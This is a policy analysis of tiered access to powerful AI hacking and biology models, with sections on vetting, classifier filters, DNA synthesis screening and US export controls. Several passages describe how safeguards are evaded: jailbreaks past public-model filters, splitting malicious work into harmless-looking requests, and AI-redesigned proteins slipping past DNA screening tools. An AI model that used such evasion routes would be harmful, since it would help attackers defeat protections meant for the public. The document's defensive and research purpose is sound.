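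Relaxing the rules as evidence arrives is also harder than it was for NIH, which could ease containment as experience showed that accidents were less likely than scientists had feared. A few years without deliberate misuse are much weaker evidence of safety, because an attacker may not have tried yet. And if a funder relaxes its rules too early, it cannot recall the model weights that developers then publish.

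Funders could still do more. Carter and Butchello ask them to provide free or cheap hosting, which would give developers an incentive to cooperate that the European code lacked. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform for sharing its biological AI tools. A funder with such a platform can write the access rules into its grants and refuse the next grant to a developer who breaks them, but this gives it no power over companies that never apply for grants.

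## Running tiered access to AI models

A company that hosts an AI model can offer several levels of access without building a separate model for each. It places filters called classifiers between the user and the model. These are programs trained to recognise requests or answers in a forbidden category, such as writing malware. When someone the company has vetted signs in, the classifiers block fewer categories.

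In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a defender asks for code that exploits a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, to confirm that a patch works. With an ordinary account, GPT-5.5 refuses or offers something safer, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With an account in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but declines to attack a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group of users, prepares that attack too, and in OpenAI's demonstration it broke into a test server. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

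The answer therefore depends on what OpenAI knows about the account holder as well as on the request.

### One model under two names

Anthropic releases its most capable model in two versions. Claude Fable is generally available and has filters for cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos is the same model with fewer filters, and only vetted users can use it.

The pairing grew out of Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company considered a general release too risky. It gave the model to organisations that secure critical software, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems first. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), about 50 took part at the start, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. The 150 that joined in June included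 power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* gave priority for later places to infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers, a design that favoured those whose failure would harm the most other people.

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it still lacked the safeguards to prevent misuse of the model's hacking skills and that, to its knowledge, so did every other developer. The difficulty was making filters both strong and precise. A week later it released Fable 5 with filters that gave up much of the precision. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* reports that Fable 5 passed questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A student who wanted help finding flaws in a software package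 would get an answer from Opus 4.8, which is more useful than a refusal.

People who work outside the filtered subjects lose little. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

The weakness of the pairing is that Fable, the public model, has all the skills of Mythos, so anyone who gets past Fable's filters has the restricted tool. If Fable lacked the dangerous skills, an attacker would gain nothing by getting past its filters.

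The same is true of Claude Opus 5.5, which is also generally available. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 matched or beat the restricted Mythos 5.1 on every hacking evaluation in the document. The company therefore set the filters with a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model past its safeguards, even though it had found no evidence of a critical one. The wider margin also blocks more legitimate requests.

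### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing with the Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser filters on less capable models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the filters on its public models block most cybersecurity work, so many defenders need membership, though programmers who only want to review their own code or patch known flaws do not.

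All three tiers of the merged programme offer the same models. They differ in how much the filters let through and in what Anthropic asks of applicants, according to its guidance, *Cyber Verification Program*. In the table below, a red team is a group that attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
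| Work allowed | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations with a red team, and security testing firms | Organisations authorised to test such systems |
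| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* adds that individual researchers need a record of reporting vulnerabilities.

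A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can qualify with one strong proof in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without one can offer a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. This alternative partly addresses the complaint that vetting favours established institutions, although firms less than a year old still can't use it. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry and usually rejects screenshots and LinkedIn profiles, so a forged letterhead like the one Larry Wayne Harris used to obtain plague bacteria would not be enough.

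An in-house red team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves every test in advance. This approval separates a security test from a crime, but it is hard for Anthropic to verify because a request to attack a server does not show who owns the server.

Every tier forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. According to Help Net Security, the filters still stop Red Team members in real time if they try to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems. The biology filters stay in place for everyone in the programme. Life scientists apply separately, through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

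The US government takes part only in the top tier, Specialized Access, where Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth "in collaboration with the US government". Applicants have to show that they are authorized to test such systems and list what they could not do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify an applicant, because Anthropic expects most operators to need only Defense Access. Existing Glasswing members moved into the top tier without a new review for the models they already used.

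Anthropic's guidance does not name the agency involved or state whether it can veto an applicant. These omissions matter most to organisations outside the United States. A European grid operator that wants its defences tested at this level needs a review involving a foreign government, and the US government had already interrupted access to Mythos 5 with an export order in June 2026.

### Keeping access with the people who passed

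Vetting achieves little if a thief can use a vetted person's account. Anthropic's members must therefore log in with a second proof of identity as well as a password. Programs that connect to the model often use an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Defense Access requires members to replace these keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will stop accepting long-lived keys and will require log-in methods that resist phishing, such as a physical security key that does not work on a fake website.

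Organisations in the two higher tiers must already use phishing-resistant log-in, and they attest that they run background checks, control their staff's devices and limit outgoing network connections. OpenAI has a similar log-in rule. Since June 2026, it has required individuals who use its most permissive hacking models to turn on extra account security.

Anthropic also limits how far access spreads inside an organisation. On most products, approval takes effect only once an administrator assigns the tier to particular people or projects. In the two higher tiers, only members of the team named in the application may use the tier, and every administrator counts towards the limit on the number of people. On Anthropic's developer platform, an organisation that exceeds the limit loses access for all its projects until it is back within the limit.

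Security firms present a harder problem because Anthropic has not vetted their customers. Membership covers work on a member's own systems, but a firm needs separate approval for each service it sells. In the simplest arrangement, the firm's staff prompt the model and review its output, and the customer receives only the finished work. A firm can also sell a defensive product built on the model if customers cannot direct the model. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that would let customers prompt the model.

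A vetted firm can use the tool for a customer and deliver a test report or a repaired program without handing over the tool itself. This arrangement applies the Foresight Institute's distinction between tools and products to a commercial contract. It also lets a small company with no security staff benefit without passing any check.

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a member's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It may also remove members for selling an unapproved service. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the guidance describes no appeal to an independent reviewer. A defender removed by mistake could still use the public models, but these block most of their work.

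### A test of the filters

Anthropic tested the tiers on Claude Opus 5.5 with CyScenarioBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can plan and carry out a cyber operation with several stages. It set the filters for each level of access and gave the model five attempts at each of ten challenges. Help Net Security reports these results:

| Access | Trials in which a filter blocked the model | Trials completed |
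|---|---|---|
| No membership | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 succeeds 67.6% of the time, almost the same as the Red Team rate of 68%. The 67.6% must come from a different set of runs or a different scoring method, because it is not a whole number of successes out of 50.

The sample is large enough to show that the filters make a big difference, but too small to measure the rates precisely. Even if each challenge counted only once, a gap between none out of ten and about seven out of ten would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the 50 trials were independent, 34 successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 79% for the true success rate.

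However, the trials are not independent, because a model that solves a challenge once will probably solve it again. Five attempts at one challenge therefore reveal less than one attempt at each of five challenges. If all five attempts at each challenge always had the same outcome, the test would contain only ten separate results, and the range would widen to about 38% to 88%. The attempts cannot always have agreed, because 34 is not a multiple of five, so the true uncertainty is somewhere between this extreme and the range for independent trials.

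The near match between 68% and 67.6% is therefore weak evidence that Red Team filters do not hinder legitimate testers. The absence of any block in 50 trials is better evidence. For people without membership, zero successes in 50 independent trials would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, or up to about 26% if each of the ten challenges counts as a single result. It is reassuring that every trial stopped at the first prompt, but the filters might not block a different ten challenges as quickly.

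The totals do not show whether the four successes under Defense Access came from one challenge or four different ones. If they all came from one, the filters probably miss a particular kind of operation, which Anthropic could fix. Successes on four different challenges would mean that the filters sometimes fail on operations they usually catch, which is harder to correct.

CyScenarioBench measures a model's skill, so the results do not show how well the filters resist disguised requests or how often the filters hinder legitimate defensive work. Anthropic warns members in every tier that they may get refusals even for work it allows.

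According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the results make Anthropic confident that it can safely share advanced hacking skills with more defenders. The results support this better for Defense Access, where the filters stopped most attacks, than for Red Team Access, where the filters stopped none. If a Red Team member uses the model to attack someone else's network, Anthropic has to rely mostly on its vetting, records and power to remove the member.

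### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Companies, governments and individual adults can ask for Daybreak Blue, which is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research, and OpenAI offers it only to approved businesses, with a few individual exceptions.

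Anthropic gives every tier its strongest models and varies only the filters, while OpenAI varies both the models and the filters. OpenAI's Blue members get fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but have the same safeguards as the public on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Looser safeguards on Astra require Red access. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model, requires Red access and a further approval.

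A freelance researcher therefore gets more from Anthropic, whose Defense Access includes Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's approach limits the damage a dishonest Blue member can do, since Blue loosens safeguards only on less advanced models. But independent researchers find many software flaws, and those who cannot join an approved business have no regular way to apply for Red.

Daybreak members also have to turn on the looser safeguards in OpenAI's coding app, where they are off by default. This keeps the extra permissions out of unrelated work. Programs that use GPT-6 Cyber through the API must connect from an internet address on an approved list, so someone with a stolen key would also need access to the member's network. OpenAI does not allow ordinary members to use Daybreak to serve customers, and directs firms that want to do so to a separate partner programme.

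In judging applications, OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that asking for identification and professional details is not expected to prevent all misuse, and that these checks work together with other safeguards.

### GPT-Rosalind

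OpenAI also restricts GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology and drug discovery. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*, the company launched it in April 2026 for qualified business customers in the United States. Customers had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit the model to approved users. At the same time, OpenAI released a free plugin that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 public databases and biology tools, so outsiders lacked only the specialised model.

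OpenAI mainly vets organisations and leaves them to control their own staff, much as Feldman and colleagues proposed for biological AI tools. This approach suits biology better than hacking, because a skilled hacker may need only a laptop, while someone who designs a protein needs a laboratory to test it.

The original rules excluded universities and everyone outside the United States, but OpenAI widened them within six months:

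- In May it started Rosalind Biodefense for vetted developers and US government partners. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI pays the costs of access, that academic and non-profit teams can apply, and that two early partners use the model to screen DNA orders.
- In September it opened the main programme to eligible organisations worldwide, as an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) records.
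- In October it began to sponsor access for eligible academic laboratories, under a plan described in OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*.

Sponsorship makes access fairer for poor laboratories that pass every check but cannot pay, though it does not help a scientist whose laboratory OpenAI considers ineligible.

### Keeping records of confidential work

An attacker can split an operation into steps that each look harmless. To notice the pattern, a company has to compare many requests, which means keeping them for a while. In June 2026 Anthropic began retaining all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days.

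Many business customers objected, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic had promised to use the records only for safety and not to train models on them, but a customer may have a legal duty to keep patients' or clients' information away from outsiders. Security testers' conversations with the model may also describe unrepaired flaws in a client's network, so stored conversations would be very useful to a thief.

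Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced in September and offers at no extra charge. Customers keep the records in cloud storage they control, and automated monitoring looks for misuse without anyone at Anthropic having to read them. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta on 24 November and can detect misuse spread across many requests. Until the system's general release, Cyber Verification Program members who already had an exemption from data retention can keep it for internal work.

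Approval for Daybreak does not include an exemption from data retention, which OpenAI grants separately. A project with such an exemption must set up a feature called Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber through the API.

Moving the records reduces the privacy problem but makes the company more dependent on its customer. By default, Anthropic's programme requires people to review what the automated monitoring flags. If the customer takes over this review, it should still work against a rogue employee or a stolen account, because the customer also wants to stop both. It is much weaker against a front company set up to obtain access, because the company would be reviewing alerts about its own misuse.

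### The case for favouring defenders

In 2025, policy researchers began to use the term "differential access" for the strategy behind these programmes. Attackers and defenders can use the same skills, so a general release also helps attackers, and a complete ban leaves defenders without help. If defenders get the skills first, they can repair their systems before attackers obtain something equivalent. The restriction only has to last long enough for the repairs, so the argument is easier to defend than one that requires a permanent restriction. In 1991, Drexler and his co-authors similarly argued that regulating nanotechnology would give defences time to develop.

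OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extends the argument to biology. It says advanced AI should give a real advantage to the institutions that prevent, detect and respond to biological threats.

The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders can turn the model's skills into protection. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, but those flaws also had to be repaired. A software company can send a patch to millions of machines in a day, whereas a vaccine developer has to run trials, manufacture doses and persuade people to take them. A head start of a few months is therefore worth less in biology, and the restriction would have to last longer to provide the same protection.

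Differential access can also leave some defenders worse off than others. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that selective access had made the AI companies a new centre of power, because a security firm's competitive position now depends partly on which models it is allowed to use. A firm that has to wait weeks for approval may lose clients to one that already has it. If criminals get a comparable model elsewhere in the meantime, the waiting firm's clients will have only older defences against better-equipped attackers.

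Anthropic's broad lowest tier reduces this problem by admitting individuals and small firms, usually within days. But it helps only defenders who know they need the tool and have someone who can use it. A small-town water company may lack both the knowledge and the staff, and would depend on a vetted firm to do the work or on suppliers to fix flaws in the software it has already bought.

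## Checking end products so that they can stay open

When a security firm delivers a program that it repaired with a restricted AI model, someone has to verify that the program is harmless. For products in general, regulators can require built-in safety features, inspect each item or certify the maker.

The Foresight Institute relied mostly on built-in safety features for nanotechnology. A device might copy itself only while it received a broadcast signal, so that switching off the transmitter would stop the copying. Designers could route the control signals through the whole device so that no part would work on its own. Replicating systems would also keep an audit trail. Such features need no inspector and work well against accidents, but they do little to stop an owner from using a working device to hurt someone. Anyone with the development tool can also build the same device without them,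 so these features depend on the tool restrictions they are supposed to complement.

Inspecting every item can catch a dangerous product from a careless or dishonest maker. But an inspector cannot test for a hazard that nobody has described, and parts that are dangerous only in combination may each pass inspection.

Certifying the maker is cheaper than checking each item, because one audit can cover millions of items. The Foresight Institute listed laboratory certification among the ways to enforce later versions of its Guidelines. A certificate shows only how the maker worked when the auditor visited, so a certified maker can still ship a bad item. Buyers can also go to an uncertified maker unless a law or a funder stops them.

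Synthetic DNA shows how these methods work in practice, because suppliers already inspect orders and the US government is adding certification and built-in controls.

### How a supplier checks a DNA order

A laboratory orders DNA by sending a supplier the genetic sequence it wants, and the supplier builds the molecule and ships it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls this step a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a molecule that can multiply in a living system. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, published by the US think tank IFP, estimates that almost every route to engineering a pandemic pathogen relies on synthetic DNA or RNA.

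The supplier's software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software makes this comparison twice, once with the DNA and once with the protein it encodes. The second comparison is needed because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. In the usual method, the software flags orders whose closest match is a known sequence of concern and clears the rest.

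When an order is flagged, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA, according to Gammack in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Suppose a university laboratory developing an antitoxin orders part of the toxin's gene. The software flags the order, and the supplier's staff confirm that the laboratory exists and that the project makes sense, then ship the DNA. They would refuse the same order from someone who could not explain it.

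Screening software does well on the threats it was built for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent developers a test set without revealing which sequences were dangerous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly. Some of the disagreements between tools arose because developers defined "sequence of concern" differently, so regulators need to settle the definition as well as test the software.

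*Beyond sequence similarity* describes the software as a test that can rule out only known threats and their close variants. The method also produces false alarms, because the databases classify sequences as dangerous mainly by the organism they come from. A harmless gene from a listed bacterium can trigger a flag.

Many suppliers may not screen. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) found in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers had publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, and a count of companies gives small and large suppliers the same weight. IFP notes that a small number of suppliers dominate the synthesis of complex genes, which are harder to make.

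IFP estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. It argues that incomplete coverage can still work if outsiders don't know which suppliers screen, since an attacker would risk detection with any of them. Certification reduces this uncertainty because researchers need to know which suppliers are certified, and an attacker could presumably find out too.

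### The law at the end of 2026

Screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, which showed what the technology could do. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the government issued its first guidance, also voluntary, in 2010.

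Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, calls this an honour system that penalises the honest. Screening costs money and delays orders, and a company that skips it may win customers that a careful rival turned away. His company would benefit from a law that imposed the same costs on its competitors, but the incentive he describes is real.

In 2024 the government made screening a condition of federal research funding. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the first stage was due to take effect on 26 April 2025 and covered sequences of 200 nucleotides or more. Nine days after that date, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*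 sets out its main terms:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and desktop synthesisers from certified suppliers.
- To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified. It must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test suppliers and software by trying to get dangerous orders past them.
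- Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy combines inspection of each order with certification of the supplier. NIST's tests replace a system in which suppliers vouched for themselves. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and a later administration can change it.

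The policy's largest gap is that it applies only to people with federal funding. About a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no such funding, and someone planning an attack wouldn't need it. The policy would stop such a person only if suppliers screened all their customers, which it encourages but does not require. Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

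Biosecurity experts found other weaknesses, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which cites an article in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but warned that someone could still divide an order among several suppliers in pieces too short to require screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that people can modify existing DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University said NIST had much to do in a short time and no assurance of funding.

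Congress could extend screening to every supplier. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar in January, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. A similar bill is before the House. NTI wants Congress to combine the two and pass the result early in its next term.

California's bill on gene synthesis suppliers and equipment makers became law on 30 September (CalMatters, *AB 1864*, 2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) analysed a May draft, which would have barred manufacturers from making or selling desktop synthesisers in the state unless they followed the 2024 federal framework. Tying a state law to a federal document in this way is risky because the document can be replaced, as the White House did with that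 framework five weeks after the bill became law.

The European Union, Britain and New Zealand have put forward guidance and legislation for systematic screening. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* criticises these efforts and the American one for concentrating on sequences from known pathogens. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggest that American rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep their American customers. That incentive is weak for suppliers with few sales in the United States. Many suppliers in poorer countries have no legal duty to screen, often because their governments have not yet considered the subject.

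### When the laboratory buys the synthesiser

A desktop synthesiser lets a laboratory make its own DNA. The manufacturer DNA Script advertises a machine that produces short single strands within hours, and it has signed distributors for Latin America, South Korea and Japan. With such a machine, researchers far from the large suppliers in Europe and the United States would no longer have to wait for deliveries.

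Selling a synthesiser also leaves no company in a position to check each product. A company that makes DNA to order sees every sequence, whereas a company that sells the machine may check the buyer once and never learn what it makes. The buyer might also lend or resell it. Under the tool-and-product rule, the customer has bought a development tool.

*SynNA Guidance 2023*, from the US health department (HHS), recommended standards for manufacturers of these machines. The November 2026 policy goes further by requiring the machine itself to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. The arrangement resembles hosted access to an AI model, except that the machine is in the user's laboratory, where a determined owner has time to tamper with it.

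Gronvall noted that the requirement applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but does not require it. Machines already in laboratories can therefore keep working without the new control. For now, machines that make only short strands are somewhat less dangerous, because users still have to assemble the strands into a gene.

### Screening proteins that AI has redesigned

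AI design tools threaten the comparison that screening relies on. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and proteins with quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone could exploit this to evade screening. The team, led from Microsoft, used open-source AI software to redesign proteins of concern on a computer, then submitted the redesigned sequences to four screening tools of the kind DNA suppliers use.

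In the study, published in *Science* in October 2025, thousands of the redesigned sequences initially passed undetected. The team then worked with the tools' developers on updates that greatly improved detection of the tested variants most likely to keep their original function.

The team used computer predictions to judge which variants were likely to work, but a predicted shape does not guarantee a working protein. A later laboratory study tested the approach with harmless proteins and suggested that the design tools then available might not be able to change a protein enough to get past the updated software without ruining its function.

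In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the updated software could still recognise fragments of the redesigned sequences. They cut 5,505 sequences of concern (most of them redesigned) and, for comparison, 1,036 harmless ones into pieces of various lengths. Two of the four tools remained reliable down to about 50 nucleotides, the minimum length in the new US policy. The third missed too many dangerous sequences and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but alternative versions from the same developers did better.

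The test was easier than real screening in two ways. At least three of the four tools had already caught each redesigned sequence when it was whole, so the results show whether cutting sequences into fragments prevents detection, not how many designs escape it altogether. The team also counted a sequence as caught if the software flagged any one of its fragments. That is reasonable when one supplier receives the whole order, but a supplier that receives only part of it has fewer chances to detect the sequence.

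The tools' performance at 50 nucleotides still varied, from about 0.5 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 means perfect sorting and 0 means no better than chance. Wittmann and colleagues warn that a tool that works well on familiar threats may do worse on heavily engineered ones, which makes it hard for suppliers to choose software.

They also expect similarity-based screening to become less effective as design tools improve. AI has already produced working enzymes and a fluorescent protein that differ greatly from their natural relatives, though all were harmless. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that every AI agent tested outperformed the median human expert on a benchmark that included evading DNA screening. Software that predicted what a sequence does could screen it without relying on resemblance, but as of July 2026 none was ready for use. Very short fragments may not contain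 enough information for such software to work.

The data files for the fragment study list every fragment and record which tools flagged it. They could help a developer find and fix gaps in a screening tool, but they could also help an attacker choose sequences that would pass. The team published its methods and general results but kept these files out of the public supplement. Researchers who want them have to apply to IBBIS, as they do for the restricted material from the *Science* study.

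This works because the general finding is useful without the files. A government can learn that screening needs improvement, and a supplier can ask for updated software, without seeing any dangerous sequences. The drawback is that outside scientists must apply for the files before they can check the analysis.

### Signed design records

Wittmann and colleagues think that reliably judging a short, heavily engineered sequence will probably require context, such as the customer's other orders. Under one proposal, AI design tools would supply some of that context by attaching a digitally signed record to each sequence they produce. The record could identify the tool and the user's stated purpose. The signature would let the DNA supplier confirm that the record came from that tool and that nobody had since altered the record or the sequence.

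Suppose a company designs a protein to block a toxin. The protein resembles nothing in the supplier's database, so the software has nothing to compare it with. A signed record showing that a vetted user designed it to bind the toxin would give the supplier a plausible explanation to check against what the customer says. If the record described an industrial enzyme instead, the supplier would have reason to ask more questions.

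The signature cannot show that the stated purpose is true, because a dishonest user could give the design tool a false explanation and the tool would sign it. Companies may also object to telling a supplier what an unpatented drug is for, so a practical record would have to reveal the purpose without revealing the whole design.

Records are most reliable when the design tool runs on its owner's server, because the owner keeps the secret key used to sign them. Someone who downloads an open-weight tool can turn off the record-keeping. A supplier could treat a missing record as suspicious, but scientists also order natural genes and sequences they designed by hand, and these would have no record either. At first, a record would therefore be more useful for clearing legitimate orders than for catching dangerous ones.

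### When the checks are too weak

Careful suppliers of synthetic DNA check the customer as well as the sequence, because inspecting the sequence cannot determine whether an order is safe. Synthetic DNA is therefore already less open than the Foresight Institute wanted compliant products to be.

If AI-designed sequences make inspection less reliable, governments could restrict the design tools more tightly. This might work for new tools that developers keep on servers. But restrictions could not make up for weak product checks for tools that have already been released, such as the open-source software that the Microsoft-led team used.

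The alternative is to restrict the product further. Suppliers could demand a reason for every order, but this would burden every biologist to catch very few people. A narrower rule would require an explanation only for sequences that resemble nothing known. HHS's 2023 guidance already included such sequences among those screening should try to address. The burden would then fall mainly on people who design new proteins, including drug developers. Signed records could lighten it for those who use participating tools.

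Gronvall also wants governments to spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural pandemics too. These defences matter more as inspection weakens, because they do not depend on recognising a dangerous order in advance.

There is no list of exploit code to check against, as there is for known pathogens, so preventing misuse has to depend more on tiered access to AI hacking models.

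## How export controls and dual-use regimes differ

In their programmes, the AI companies decide who gets access based mostly on what applicants can prove about themselves, whereas export controls depend mostly on the applicant's country. Export controls are also much older, carry criminal penalties and already cover the chips that developers use to build AI models.

### How an export control decides a case

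The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main US rules for dual-use goods, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts that determine an exporter's duties: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do, such as financing a weapons project.

Suppose a company wants to export a gravity meter, which geologists use to look for oil and which can also help a submarine navigate. The company would work through these steps:

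1. **Item.** It finds the meter's entry on the Commerce Control List. The entry gives three reasons for control: national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism.
2. **Destination.** It looks up the buyer's country in a table called the Country Chart. An X under any of those three reasons means that the export needs a licence.
3. **User and use.** It checks that the buyer is not on a list of barred parties and will not use the meter for a prohibited purpose, such as missile development.
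4. **Exception.** It looks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission for a certain kind of export. Exceptions generally do not override the bans on particular users and uses.
5. **Licence.** If no exception applies, it applies to BIS, which can approve the export, attach conditions or refuse.

Exporters do most of this work themselves. BIS must classify an item if the exporter asks, but an exporter who misclassifies an item is still responsible for any missing licence. Items not on the list go into a residual category called EAR99 and usually need a licence only if the country, user or use is a problem. Officials therefore don't review most exports beforehand, whereas the owner of a hosted AI model can see every request.

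Conditions on a licence can resemble tiered access. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) changed how officials review applications to sell certain AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. The conditions include a cap on shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. The Chinese recipient must also screen its users so that barred parties do not get remote access to the chips.

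### Controlled technology and published material

The Commerce Control List separates products from the tools that make them, but it controls both. One entry covers composite structures, and another covers the machines that produce or inspect them. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* amended the second entry. The division between products and tools only helps to organise the list, unlike the Foresight Institute's version of it.

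The list also covers "technology", which here means information. *Technology Definitions*, from DTSA, a Pentagon office that reviews technology transfers, reproduces the legal definition, which covers information in any form that is necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. This includes conversation and what a visitor learns by looking at a machine. *Export Controlled Technology*, from SLAC, a US national laboratory, explains that "development" covers everything before serial production, including design research and prototypes. "Production" includes manufacture, assembly and testing, and "use" includes operation, installation and repair. For an enrichment centrifuge, the design calculations would be development technology, the assembly instructions would be production technology, and the repair manual would be use technology.

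A deemed export, such as showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, is treated as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. In an example from BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, an Indian who becomes a British citizen counts as British, even if he keeps his Indian citizenship. BIS's *Deemed exports* adds that the deemed export rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States or to naturalised citizens.

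An employer can apply this test in minutes by checking a passport, but nationality is poor evidence of what someone intends. A foreign student with an excellent record may need a licence to see a design that an American with a motive to misuse it can study without one.

The regulations rely less on nationality when a company abroad wants to share technology with its own foreign staff. Under one option that BIS allows, the company screens a permanent employee for substantive contacts with countries under a US arms embargo, has the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement, and keeps the screening records for at least five years. Under the rule, nationality does not in itself prohibit access, but substantive contacts with those countries create a presumption of risk. This is closer to how a vetting programme would judge an applicant.

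All these rules exempt most published information. Software or technology counts as published once anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction, for instance from a library or a public website. The results of fundamental research are also exempt if the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no restrictions on doing so. Exceptions include some encryption software and ready-to-use files for making guns.

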